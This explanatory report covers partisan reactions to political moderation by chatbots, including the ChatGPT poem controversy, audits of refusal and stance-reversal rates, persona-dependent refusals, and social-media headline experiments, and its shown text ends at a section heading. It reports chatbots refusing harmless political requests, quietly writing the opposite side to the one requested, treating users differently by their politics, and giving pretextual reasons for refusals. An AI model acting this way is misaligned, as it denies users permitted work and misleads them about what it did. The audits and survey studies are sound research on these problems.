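# How Democrats and Republicans React When Chatbots Moderate Political Content

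## What it means for a chatbot to moderate political content

A chatbot is a program that answers written requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, will usually draft a cover letter or explain a tax law when asked. But chatbots sometimes decline political requests or answer with something other than what the user wanted. Both are results of moderation, which means any rule or trained behavior that makes a chatbot withhold, limit or alter content a user asked for.

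In the best-known American case, Twitter users noticed in late January 2023 that ChatGPT would write a poem admiring President Joe Biden but not one admiring former president Donald Trump. Henry Brechter, managing editor of the media-ratings company AllSides, opened an account on January 31 to try it and got the same result. According to AllSides' *Biased AI?*, the chatbot said it was neutral and declined to glorify people "associated with divisive and controversial actions or statements", but wrote the Biden poem without objection. The fact-checking site Snopes also confirmed the result that day. A tweet about the two answers drew 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI but since cut ties with it, called the matter "a serious concern".

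Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports that ChatGPT refused again in mid-April 2023, but when asked in early May, it wrote the Trump poem too. The report also warns that a chatbot can answer the same request differently at different times because chance plays a part in how it composes text, so a single screenshot is weak evidence of a rule.

Most of the people who objected were conservatives. Guynn (2023), in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, described Republicans who had accused technology companies for years of suppressing their views and who feared that chatbots would do the same. But we can't tell from the poem why they objected. They may have disliked seeing a chatbot refuse any harmless request, or they may have disliked this refusal because the poem would have praised a politician they supported. Or they may have accepted refusals in general and objected to the unequal treatment, as Brechter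 did. To distinguish these reasons, we would need cases that were not available in 2023, such as a chatbot refusing the Biden poem or refusing both poems.

### Where moderation enters

Such a chatbot runs on a large language model, a statistical system that produces text by predicting the next word. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), published two weeks after the poem affair, describes how the company builds one. The model first learns to continue sentences by training on a huge quantity of internet text, from which it picks up grammar, facts and some of the biases. In the next stage, called fine-tuning, human reviewers rate sample answers under company guidelines, and the model shifts toward the kind of answer they rate well. Nobody writes an instruction for every possible request, so the model generalises from the ratings, and OpenAI compares the process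 to training a dog.

Moderation can enter at four points, the first of which is company policy. Anthropic forbids customers from using its chatbot, Claude, for deceptive political campaigns or misleading claims about voting. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates the Spec's hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults that a user can change by asking.

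A company can train a chatbot to follow its policy by rewarding certain traits. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the traits it has rewarded, including a reluctance to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". A company can also place standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before every conversation, and run classifiers, which are separate programs that scan for signs of a forbidden use. Policy, training, system prompts and classifiers all appear in Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), on its preparations for the American midterms. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes combining safeguards in this way as a common strategy among developers, who want to limit the damage when any one of them fails.

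Users see a chatbot's output but not the layer that produced it, which made the poem dispute hard to settle. The conservative commentator Alexander Zubatov told Semafor that some of ChatGPT's disclaimers looked "hard coded" by engineers. Semafor's sources said that OpenAI had never made a rule or trained the model to avoid Trump, and that its researchers had already noticed "refusals" where ChatGPT should have answered. Reviewers may have marked down incendiary text, and because a lot of online writing about Trump is incendiary, the model may have overgeneralized. That explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the company could check it. OpenAI maintained that any such biases were "bugs, not features", but conceded that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it shouldn't have.

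Company policy has since changed. Under the version that OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), its models should be willing to discuss any subject unless doing so would seriously harm someone. Later that year, its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) listed political refusals as one of five forms of political bias.

### Refusals and soft moderation

Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University distinguish between hard and soft moderation in a chapter of *That Violates My Policies*, a report led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025). This distinction matters most for public reactions. In hard moderation, the chatbot declines the request and says so. In soft moderation, it answers but changes what the user asked for.

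A user might ask a chatbot for a Facebook post in favour of photo identification at polling places. The chatbot refuses if it replies only "I can't help with political persuasion", and moderates softly if it instead writes a post *against* photo identification.

Users can easily tell when a chatbot refuses a request, but they may not notice soft moderation, especially when the chatbot only weakens an argument. People don't complain about moderation they haven't noticed, so public complaints are a poor guide to how common each kind is. When Greene and Shapiro tested several models, they got no refusals, but a fair number of posts argued the opposite side from the one requested.

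Definitions of a refusal also differ, which affects any count. OpenAI counts a political refusal as bias only if the model had no valid justification under the company's own rules, while Anthropic counts any failure to help with or answer the request. The broader definition is better for studying public reactions because users see the refusal but usually not the rule behind it.

### How a refusal differs from a removed post

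Much of what researchers know about partisans and moderation comes from social media, and the 2023 complaints about chatbots drew heavily on earlier disputes over social media. But as Greene and Shapiro point out in the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, earlier systems mostly filtered and ranked existing content, whereas chatbots produce it. A post that a platform removes has already been written and other people could read it, but when a chatbot refuses a request, there is no text yet. The user can still rephrase the request, try a competitor or write the text without help.

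A chatbot's refusal is more personal than the removal of a social media post. Experiments on social media moderation typically show respondents a stranger's post, such as a false headline, and ask whether the platform should remove it. A chatbot refuses users' own requests, right when they make them.

A chatbot also moderates content in private. Semafor noted that ChatGPT sends its answers to one person at a time, while social media pushes divisive material to the widest audience. ChatGPT's refusal to write the poem became public only because somebody tweeted it, and most of the millions who saw the tweet were reading another person's conversation. Their reaction may be closer to what social media experiments measure than the reaction of the user who asked for the poem.

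These differences could make people either more or less accepting of moderation by chatbots than by social media platforms. False posts are usually removed because they might mislead readers. That reason is weaker for a text that has no readers yet, so people might find a refusal harder to justify than a removal. But a refusal also does less harm to the user. Findings from social media can suggest hypotheses about chatbots, but those hypotheses still need to be tested on chatbots.

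### Partisans, congenial content and what surveys measure

In American survey research, a partisan is someone who identifies with the Democratic or Republican party. Many Americans call themselves independents, so researchers commonly ask them which party they feel closer to and count these "leaners" with that party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a survey experiment with 2,144 Americans who discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. Including leaners makes each group larger and presumably somewhat less partisan on average.

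Content is congenial if it favours the respondent's own party or views, and uncongenial if it favours the other side. A poem in praise of Trump is congenial to most Republicans and uncongenial to most Democrats. Some researchers use similar terms for the chatbot itself. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), a "congruent" bot is one designed to share the participant's political leaning. This distinction matters because a neutral chatbot can produce congenial content, and a congruent one can refuse to.

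With these terms the question of the poem becomes a matter of arithmetic. Suppose people rate the unfairness of a refusal from 1 to 7, with these invented results:

| | Trump poem refused | Biden poem refused | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Democrats | 3 | 5 | 4 |

In each party, refusing congenial content scores two points higher than refusing uncongenial content, a difference called the congeniality effect. Republicans' average score across the two poems is also one point higher than Democrats', and this difference is the party gap. The 2023 controversy provided some evidence about the top left cell and very little about the other three.

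Perceived bias is a respondent's judgement that a chatbot favours one political side, whether or not it does. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured it by asking whether ChatGPT has a strong or weak left-wing bias, is relatively neutral, or has a weak or strong right-wing bias. They counted the people who saw any bias against their own party and excluded those who answered "don't know". Actual bias is harder to determine. Anthropic tests for it by giving a model matched requests from opposite political sides and comparing the answers, but concedes that there is no agreed definition.

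Trust is also usually a self-rating, such as how much a respondent trusts AI to give reliable information. Researchers may also ask whether people would use the chatbot again, and the two measures can change by different amounts. In a study of chatbot answers rather than refusals, DiGiuseppe and Robison warned respondents in strong terms that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Willingness to have a similar conversation again fell by 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), while general trust fell by only 0.10.

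### The hostile media effect

Research on television news suggests that even a chatbot that treated both parties identically might not look fair to either. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news. The coverage was about the massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Chatila refugee camps in Lebanon in September 1982, and Israel's responsibility for it. Of the students, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as mixed or neutral.

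The students then rated the programmes on a nine-point scale, where 1 meant a strong bias against Israel, 5 meant fair and 9 meant a strong bias in its favour. The pro-Israeli students gave an average of 2.9 and the pro-Arab students 6.7, so each group thought the same broadcasts favoured the other side. This tendency of committed partisans to see even-handed coverage as slanted against them is called the hostile media effect.

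Vallone and colleagues found two reasons why each side saw bias against it. The first is that the two sides judged fairness by different standards. Lee Ross, one of the three researchers, later explained to the Washington Post that if one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it is white, both will call someone who says it is grey biased. The second is that the two sides perceived the content differently. Pro-Arab students recalled 42 percent of the references to Israel as favourable, while pro-Israeli students recalled 16 percent as favourable. The two sides still disagreed about fairness after the researchers adjusted for these differences in perception, so both mechanisms seem to contribute. Students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side.

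The experiment was limited by the lack of an independent measure of fairness, and the neutral students' rating, 3.8, was closer to that of the pro-Israeli students. Vallone and colleagues had also found mixed results around the 1980 presidential election, which is more relevant to American party politics. In a telephone survey of 160 registered voters three days before the vote, about two thirds called the media generally fair, but 89 percent of those who saw bias thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate specific newspaper and magazine articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those participants felt strongly about either candidate. Later work has found more support for the idea. Huh, Kubin and von Sikorski (2025), in *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?*,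 cite many replications and a meta-analysis that found small to moderate effects.

The theory predicts that both parties will complain about a chatbot that refuses both poems. A Republican who thinks Trump has earned praise and Biden hasn't will see equal refusal as unfair to Trump, and a Democrat who thinks the opposite will see it as unfair to Biden. Vallone and colleagues expected similar complaints about referees and labour arbitrators. People might give a machine more benefit of the doubt. In two American experiments with 1,197 participants, Huh and colleagues presented a balanced article on gun regulation and varied only the supposed author. Readers saw less hostility in the article when they believed AI had written it, perhaps because people assume a machine has no politics. The effect did not appear among readers who already liked AI. These experiments tested only news articles, however,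 and conservatives in 2023 plainly did not assume that ChatGPT had no politics.

The Stanford students all watched the same broadcasts, but chatbot users see the answers to their own requests. If Republicans mostly ask for Republican material, a chatbot that refuses partisan material even-handedly will mostly refuse them Republican material. They could conclude that it is biased against them even if they perceive its answers accurately. Democrats who mostly ask for Democratic material could conclude the same.

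## What chatbots refuse or redirect, and for whom

Republicans who say that chatbots refuse their requests more often than Democrats' could be right. If so, partisan psychology explains less of their complaints. Researchers can check with audits, in which they send a chatbot many requests and record its responses to see how often it refuses or moderates softly, and whether it does so more to one side. All of the audits below are of chatbots rather than social media, and most involve no human users.

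### Asking for both sides of an argument

The poem affair involved a single pair of requests. Greene and Shapiro, in their chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, built a larger set from news headlines. They collected headlines from 30 popular sites, ranging from NPR and the New York Times to Breitbart and Infowars, and drew 50 at random from the first 19 days of June 2025. Language models turned each headline into several opinion questions, such as whether the government should preserve $1.1 billion in funding for public broadcasting. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 264 questions.

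The researchers put every question to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4 and V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They asked each model to answer yes with reasons, answer no with reasons, and write a social media post arguing each side, which made 1,056 requests per model. GPT-4o then classified the stance of every output as affirmative, negative or unclear, and the researchers compared that with the stance they had asked for. The classifications matched those of human coders 89 percent of the time.

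None of the models refused any request, and their direct answers took the requested side more than 90 percent of the time. But when Greene and Shapiro asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek each argued "yes" 22 percent of the time. When they asked for "yes", GPT-4o argued "no" 11 percent of the time and DeepSeek 13 percent. Grok and Gemini argued the opposite side only 2 to 6 percent of the time.

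Some of these reversals may be mistakes. The classifier makes errors, and the instructions for the posts were complicated. The model had to find arguments for one side, then write a casual post that never mentioned the question, and it could lose track of which side it was supposed to take. But with the same instructions and classifier, Gemini almost always took the assigned side. GPT-4o's reversals also clustered on certain issues, which random mistakes wouldn't do.

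GPT-4o reversed four of the five posts it was asked to write against free speech principles, arguing the opposite side. One was supposed to argue that a university could suspend a professor over comments about Gaza without infringing academic freedom, but GPT-4o defended the professor. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each reversed three of five posts against public funding. DeepSeek also defended China when asked for a post accusing China of destabilising the Middle East. All four models reversed some of the posts on LGBT topics, which included a request for a post saying that people should feel ashamed of being bisexual.

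Several of these reversals would frustrate a Republican more than a Democrat. Cutting public broadcasting and firing officials at independent agencies were policies of the Trump administration in 2025, and the models often reversed posts that defended the cuts or played down the firings. GPT-4o also declined to argue that Elon Musk should face serious consequences for funding Democrats. But every model produced the posts it was asked for in favour of sending the National Guard to quell riots in California. Greene and Shapiro sorted the reversals by issue rather than by party, and some issues had only five questions, so one reversed post could move that issue's reversal rate by 20 points. Their results suggest a partisan tilt but can't establish one.

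How the questions were written probably also explains part of the gap between "yes" and "no". The models were told to write questions that took the headline for granted, so arguing "no" sometimes meant defending something hardly anyone believes. For example, DeepSeek wouldn't argue "no" on whether event organisers should always prioritise attendees' safety. A reversal like that is soft moderation under the definition used here, but it's hard to imagine either party objecting to it.

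### Why refusal rates differ so much

In February 2024, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank now based at Vanderbilt University, tested six leading chatbots. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *AI chatbots refuse to produce ‘controversial’ output* (2024) reports that the chatbots refused 40 percent of 140 prompts, none of which were requests for hate speech. The prompts covered contested subjects, such as whether transgender women should compete in women's sports and what part European colonialism played in today's inequality.

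The think tank repeated the exercise in 2025 with eight newer models and 64 prompts for each. The Future of Free Speech (2025) found that refusals had become less common, though the models still differed widely. According to the executive summary of its report, *That Violates My Policies*, Grok 4 got a perfect score on the prompts, while Alibaba's Qwen3 systematically refused them. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all become more willing to engage. Every model except DeepSeek's was more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post, which resembles what Greene and Shapiro found. The think tank suggests that models may be more sensitive to requests for advocacy, since a post is ready to publish.

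Chatbots rarely refused in an audit that asked them only to repeat text. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that sends the same requests to chatbots about every two weeks. The researchers used 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, mostly from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects. They chose Wikipedia for its neutral style, so that a refusal would more likely reflect the topic than the wording. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent. DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese.

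GPT-4.1's refusals centred on pages about American politicians, most often Joe Biden, followed by Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. This ranking may not reflect political bias, because about 70 percent of the model's refusals cited the length of the text, and pages about presidents tend to be long. But length may not have been the real reason. The model refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs for being too long, yet it repeated more than 380 longer pages.

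Dai and colleagues also saw sudden changes that OpenAI had not announced. GPT-5 refused none of the abortion pages until early September 2025, when it began refusing two of them, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", or 20 percent. About a week later, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the same category reached 30 percent. The researchers then sent GPT-4.1 the page on anti-abortion movements, which it had not refused before, another 100 times. It refused 75 times, so a user or auditor who tried the page only once could have gotten either result.

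One audit finds 40 percent and another finds zero largely because they used different prompts. The Future of Free Speech picked controversial requests, so a high rate was to be expected. Greene and Shapiro used whatever was in the news, including some very mild questions that few company policies would stop a chatbot from answering with encyclopedia facts. Even recent models refuse some kinds of political writing fairly often. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that models refused requests for flyers and poems criticising governments 14 percent of the time for countries that permit such criticism and 34 percent for countries that restrict it.

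The models changed too. The 2024 tests came before OpenAI and its competitors began trying to reduce refusals, and GPT-5's low refusal rate in AI Watchman fits OpenAI's description of the model.

How a study defines refusal can affect the refusal rate even more than which model it tests. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) counts a chatbot as refusing if it gives no view of its own, even when it explains both sides at length. By this standard, when simulated users asked whether abortion should be legal, Google's Gemma 4 refused every time, and four other systems refused between 76 and 92 percent of the time. Only GPT-5.5 usually took a position, refusing 7 percent of the time. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, left out replies that failed to repeat the page but did not openly decline.

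Timoneda's definition is useful for studying whether chatbots express opinions, but it's too broad for studying most complaints about moderation. Someone who asks for an essay and gets a lecture has reason to feel refused, while someone who asks whether abortion should be legal may be satisfied with a fair summary of the debate. The rates in these audits therefore can't be averaged into one figure for how often chatbots refuse political requests.

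### Whether chatbots refuse conservative content more

A chatbot could treat the parties unequally by refusing more conservative content than liberal content, no matter who asks. Early evidence suggests that this happens. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes the think tank's 2024 finding that chatbots would generally argue one side of an issue but not the other. The think tank called its evidence on this point anecdotal. In one of its examples, chatbots would not write Facebook posts against letting transgender women compete in women's sports.

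Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel tested left-wing and right-wing requests more systematically in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (2025), using the paid version of ChatGPT in January and February 2024. They took 19 political themes from a Pew quiz, including the size of government and American military supremacy. For each theme, they asked ChatGPT to create three images, one each from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective.

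ChatGPT drew all 19 left-wing images but refused three of the right-wing ones, two about race and one about acceptance of transgender people. When the researchers asked why, it answered that such an image could spread "stereotypes, misinformation, or bias". It complied when they asked for a "moderate right-wing perspective" instead.

With only three refusals, all of them would fall on the same side a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to fall on either. The result is more convincing than that suggests because all three concerned race or gender, where a model trained to avoid stereotypes might well treat "right-wing" as a warning sign. That would be an asymmetry in what users could get, even if nobody at OpenAI intended it. But Motoki and colleagues were testing images, and a chatbot may follow different rules for text.

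Conservatives therefore had some grounds for complaint in 2023 and early 2024, at least on race and gender. Their case is weaker for later models. By mid-2025, the evidence of a tilt consists mainly of Greene and Shapiro's reversed posts. They didn't classify those posts by party, and one of the models with the most reversals was Chinese.

### Whether the user's politics matter

A chatbot could also respond differently to the same request depending on who sends it. Researchers test this by inventing users who differ only in what they reveal about themselves.

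*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) ran an early version of this experiment on GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation began with a short biography of the user, followed by a sensitive request. Some requests were conservative, such as how to dismantle public healthcare, and others were liberal, such as a case for nationalising major industries. GPT-3.5 refused conservative requests 44 percent of the time when the user was conservative and 76 percent when the user was liberal. It refused liberal requests 40 percent of the time for liberal users and 68 percent for conservative users.

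GPT-3.5 refused both liberals and conservatives less often when they asked for content that fit their views. The researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency of models to go along with whatever the user seems to believe. Their method exaggerates how often refusals happened, because they kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some of 22 test personas but not for all. Still, the overall rates were nearly equal, with GPT-3.5 refusing conservatives 56 percent of the time and liberals 58 percent, averaged over both kinds of request.

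Li and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 biographies of users who were American football fans, without mentioning politics. The model tended to treat supporters of teams with more Republican fans the way it treated conservatives.

Newer models are less symmetrical. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, wrote 2,700 biographies that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. They attached these to questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia, and asked each model to pick an answer on a five-point scale. A refusal here means that the model declined to give an opinion on a policy, not that it declined to write something for the user.

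The differences were largest for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama. The table shows how often each model refused on the first attempt:

| Model | Conservative user | Neutral user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (older model) | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |

All three models refused conservatives more often than liberals. For the Llama models, the gap appeared on every topic. But Haiku also refused liberals more often than people with no stated leaning, so some of its refusals may be a response to any declared ideology. Its refusals were concentrated on abortion, where it refused 72 percent of the time.

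Most of the other models in the audit refused too rarely for there to be a large gap between groups. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4 percent of the questions, and five models from other developers refused fewer than 1 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite openly refused only 5.4 percent, with little difference between groups. But even after retries, it failed to give a usable rating for 47 percent of the questions from conservatives and 37 percent of those from liberals. Usually it wrote a general overview of the issue without picking an answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues would have missed most of that gap if they had counted only open refusals.

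Timoneda used more natural conversations, in which simulated users revealed their views on abortion over several messages, asked "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The users' views fell on a five-step scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and each system had 50 conversations with each type of user. Claude Opus 4.8, a larger Anthropic model, took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral instead refused more often the more conservative the user was, by 3 to 6 percentage points per step. Grok refused liberals and conservatives about equally often.

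One Claude model refused conservatives more and another refused strong conservatives less, but they were doing different tasks. Haiku read a ready-made biography and had to choose a number, whereas Opus had a long conversation with someone who kept pushing for an answer. Opus's pattern also didn't carry over to Catalan independence, where it refused 96 percent of the time regardless of the user's views. Anyone claiming that a company's chatbots disfavour conservatives therefore needs to specify the model, the topic and the kind of request.

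Opus also wasn't clearly treating strong conservatives better. It argued for legal abortion in some of those answers and for restrictions in others. A conservative who pressed for an opinion and got a liberal one might have preferred a refusal.

Users would have trouble detecting any of this on their own. Timoneda points out that a person who gets no answer can't know that somebody else got one. People would have to compare conversations to see the difference.

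### An audit of real accounts

Most of these audits reached the models through an API, an interface for software developers, and the users were invented. People who open ChatGPT get a somewhat different product, which has its own standing instructions and can use earlier conversations to adapt its answers.

The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit that dealt with both problems. From October 31 to November 3, just before the midterm elections, Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The participants installed a browser extension that used their own accounts to ask ChatGPT about the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension sent each question four times, twice with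 ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off.

Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). The judges were not told which answers drew on memory. To allow for chance variation, the researchers used the difference between two answers without memory as a baseline. The difference between an answer with memory and one without exceeded this baseline by 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

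Turning memory on also moved the answers towards the participant's own party, whether Democratic or Republican, by 0.10 standard deviations. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone hardly changed. These results are preliminary, and the effect is small enough that an individual user would be unlikely to notice it, though it could add up across millions of conversations.

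The Princeton team measured slant and personalisation, so their results don't include a refusal rate for each party. But when people asked how they should vote, ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 responses, so almost nobody in either party got one. Most of the other 574 would probably count as refusals under Timoneda's definition. Under a narrower definition, they might all count as answers, since ChatGPT could describe the candidates without choosing one.

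If memory affects moderation the way it affects slant, partisans may now find ChatGPT a little more accommodating than API audits suggest. It would also make complaints harder to check, because two people could send the same request and get different treatment for reasons neither can see. These audits did not test for this effect directly.

None of these audits can show how people reacted. The Princeton participants read every answer before sharing it with the researchers, but the published results come from the AI judges' ratings. The other audits had no Republican or Democratic users who could react to a refusal.

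## What experiments on social media found about party and agreement

Unlike the audits, experiments on social media moderation record how real Democrats and Republicans react, and some vary which side the content favours. Respondents judged headlines and posts, not chatbot refusals, but the studies can still separate a general dislike of moderation from a dislike of seeing one's own side moderated, which were mixed together in the poem affair.

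### Three reasons to disagree about removing a post

*Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) describes three reasons why the parties might disagree about what a platform should remove. One headline in the experiment falsely claimed that Joe Biden had violated his own mask mandate hours after signing it. Some Republicans might want the platform to keep the headline because they believe it. This disagreement comes from a fact gap, a difference between the parties in what they think is false. Other Republicans might know the claim is false but want it to stay up because it embarrasses Biden. Appel and colleagues call this party promotion. Others might know it's false and not care whom it embarrasses, but think platforms shouldn't remove false political claims. If that view is more common in one party than in the other,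 there is a preference gap.

A preference gap should look the same whichever party a headline helps. Party promotion should make people more lenient towards headlines that help their own party, which is a congeniality effect. But a fact gap can also produce this effect, because people more readily believe claims that suit their side. To detect party promotion, researchers therefore have to get respondents to agree on the facts, or at least find out what respondents believe.

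### False headlines from both sides

The polling company Ipsos ran the survey for the Knight Foundation in the summer of 2021. The analysis covers 1,120 people, of whom 673 called themselves Democrats and 447 Republicans. Appel and colleagues excluded everyone who chose "independent", so the partisans in their sample are probably a little more committed than those in studies that also count independents who lean toward a party.

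Each respondent saw two headlines that looked like Facebook posts, one favouring each party, in random order. The headlines came from a set of 18 claims that Snopes had rated false, nine favouring each party. One pro-Democratic headline claimed that Donald Trump had once evicted a disabled veteran for owning a small therapy dog, and one pro-Republican headline claimed that Democrats were trying to rename Mother's Day "Birthing People's Day". Each headline came with a note that fact-checkers had established it as false. The researchers hoped this would close the fact gap, leaving only disagreement that came from preferences or party promotion.

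Respondents then answered three questions about each headline: whether the platform should remove it, whether they would call its removal "censorship", and whether they would anonymously report it as harmful. These are the shares who said yes:

| | Democrats, other side's headline | Democrats, own side's headline | Republicans, other side's headline | Republicans, own side's headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
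| Remove it | 75% | 64% | 34% | 34% |
| Report it as harmful | 56% | 43% | 25% | 28% |
| Call removal censorship | 28% | 29% | 65% | 65% |

About a third of Republicans wanted the platform to remove a headline, and about two thirds called removal censorship, whether the headline favored Democrats or Republicans. This suggests that they didn't oppose moderation mainly to protect their own side, since that motive should have made them keener to remove the pro-Democratic headlines.

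Democrats were 11 percentage points less likely to want a headline removed if it helped their party, and 13 points less likely to report it. But they were no more likely to call its removal censorship. Some Democrats apparently wanted a headline that helped their party to stay up, but didn't think it would be wrong for the platform to remove it.

These differences are small next to the gap between the parties. Averaged over both kinds of headline, 69 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans wanted removal. According to the supplement by Appel and colleagues, a larger share of Democrats than Republicans wanted removal for 17 of the 18 headlines, so the gap doesn't depend on a few unusual ones. The exception was a pro-Democratic headline that 49 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats wanted to remove. Only 100 to 140 people rated each headline, so this exception could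 easily be due to chance.

### Respondents who didn't believe the fact-checkers

Despite the note about fact-checkers, respondents rated about a fifth of the headlines as somewhat or very accurate. They were more likely to believe headlines that favored their own party. Democrats believed 25 percent of the pro-Democratic headlines and 11 percent of the pro-Republican ones. Republicans believed 32 percent of the pro-Republican headlines and 21 percent of the pro-Democratic ones. Some of what looked like party promotion among Democrats could therefore have been sincere belief.

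Appel and colleagues checked this in three ways, first by looking only at respondents who rated a headline inaccurate. In this group, 76 percent of Democrats and 42 percent of Republicans wanted removal, so the gap was almost as wide as before. Democrats' leniency towards their own side shrank from 11 points to 7. Republicans who accept a fact-checker's verdict may be unusual for their party, which weakens the comparison. But they are presumably more comfortable with moderation than other Republicans, and most of them still didn't want the platform to remove a headline they had rated inaccurate.

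The second check used only eight headlines that both parties rated as inaccurate on average. Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want them removed.

The third was a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, here belief in the headline. Belief accounted for about 62 percent of Democrats' leniency on removal and 32 percent of their leniency on reporting. That leaves about 4 points of party promotion on removal and 7 on reporting. Belief explained very little of the gap between the parties. The method assumes that nothing else influences both what people believe and what they want removed. This is hard to guarantee, but the researchers found that even fairly large violations wouldn't overturn their conclusions.

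The preference gap passes all three tests easily. Party promotion among Democrats also passes, but it's a small effect.

### Why a study has to moderate both sides

Appel and colleagues could separate the effect of party from the effect of agreement because every participant judged headlines from both sides. A study of chatbots needs the same design.

Suppose researchers show people a chatbot's refusal and record Y, the percentage who call it biased. Let R be 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats. Let O be 1 if the chatbot refused content from the respondent's own side and 0 if it refused content from the other side. Then

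Y = a + bR + cO + d(R×O)

Here *a* is the percentage among Democrats when the chatbot refuses Republican content, and *b* is how much higher the percentage is among Republicans when it refuses Democratic content. So *b* compares the two parties when the chatbot refuses the other side's content. The congeniality effect is *c* among Democrats and *c* + *d* among Republicans, so *d* is how much larger the effect is among Republicans.

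Now imagine two worlds, with invented numbers for the share who call the refusal biased:

| | Chatbot refuses the other side | Chatbot refuses their own side |
|---|---|---|
| First world, Democrats | 30% | 50% |
| First world, Republicans | 50% | 70% |
| Second world, Democrats | 30% | 30% |
| Second world, Republicans | 70% | 70% |

In the first world, *a* is 30, *b* is 20, *c* is 20 and *d* is 0. Republicans complain more than Democrats, and members of both parties complain more when the chatbot refuses their own side. In the second world, *b* is 40 while *c* and *d* are both 0. Republicans complain much more than Democrats, but it makes no difference whose content the chatbot refused.

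If the researchers refuse only conservative content, they can't distinguish these worlds, because in both, 30 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans call the refusal biased. Conservative content is the other side's for Democrats and their own side's for Republicans. The 40-point difference equals *b* + *c* + *d*, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much each term contributes. A conservative commentator could attribute the difference to principle and a liberal one could attribute it to self-interest, and both explanations would fit the data.

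An experiment that also tests refusals of liberal content can distinguish the two scenarios. In the first, half of each party would call refusing liberal content biased. In the second, the figures would still be 30 and 70 percent.

The same equation fits the headline experiment, though Appel and colleagues wrote an equivalent version with a separate term for each party. For the share wanting removal, *a* is 75, *b* is −41, *c* is −11 and *d* is 11. The signs differ from the invented example because this question measures support for moderation rather than complaints about it. Republicans protecting their own side can't explain the whole difference between the parties, because the difference is still 30 points when the headline helps Democrats. A study with only the pro-Republican headlines would have found 75 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans in favour of removal, and couldn't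 have ruled out that explanation.

The two sides' content also has to be equally objectionable, and the headline experiment is weaker on this point. The pro-Republican headlines included claims that Biden had used a racial slur and that his Department of Energy had blocked Texas from increasing its power supply before a deadly storm. The pro-Democratic ones included claims that Melania Trump had a private bedroom on Air Force One and that Senator Ted Cruz had got a Shakespeare quotation wrong. Appel and colleagues tried to balance the sets for intensity and topic, but pretested them on only 20 people.

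The finding that only Democrats engage in party promotion is less certain than the preference gap, because it could partly reflect differences between the headlines. If people in both parties found the pro-Republican headlines slightly worse and were five or six points more willing to remove them, the same results would mean that each party spared its own side by five or six points. The two tendencies would cancel out among Republicans and add up to 11 points among Democrats. The preference gap would not change, because both parties would have shifted by the same amount.

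### When the speaker or the target has a party

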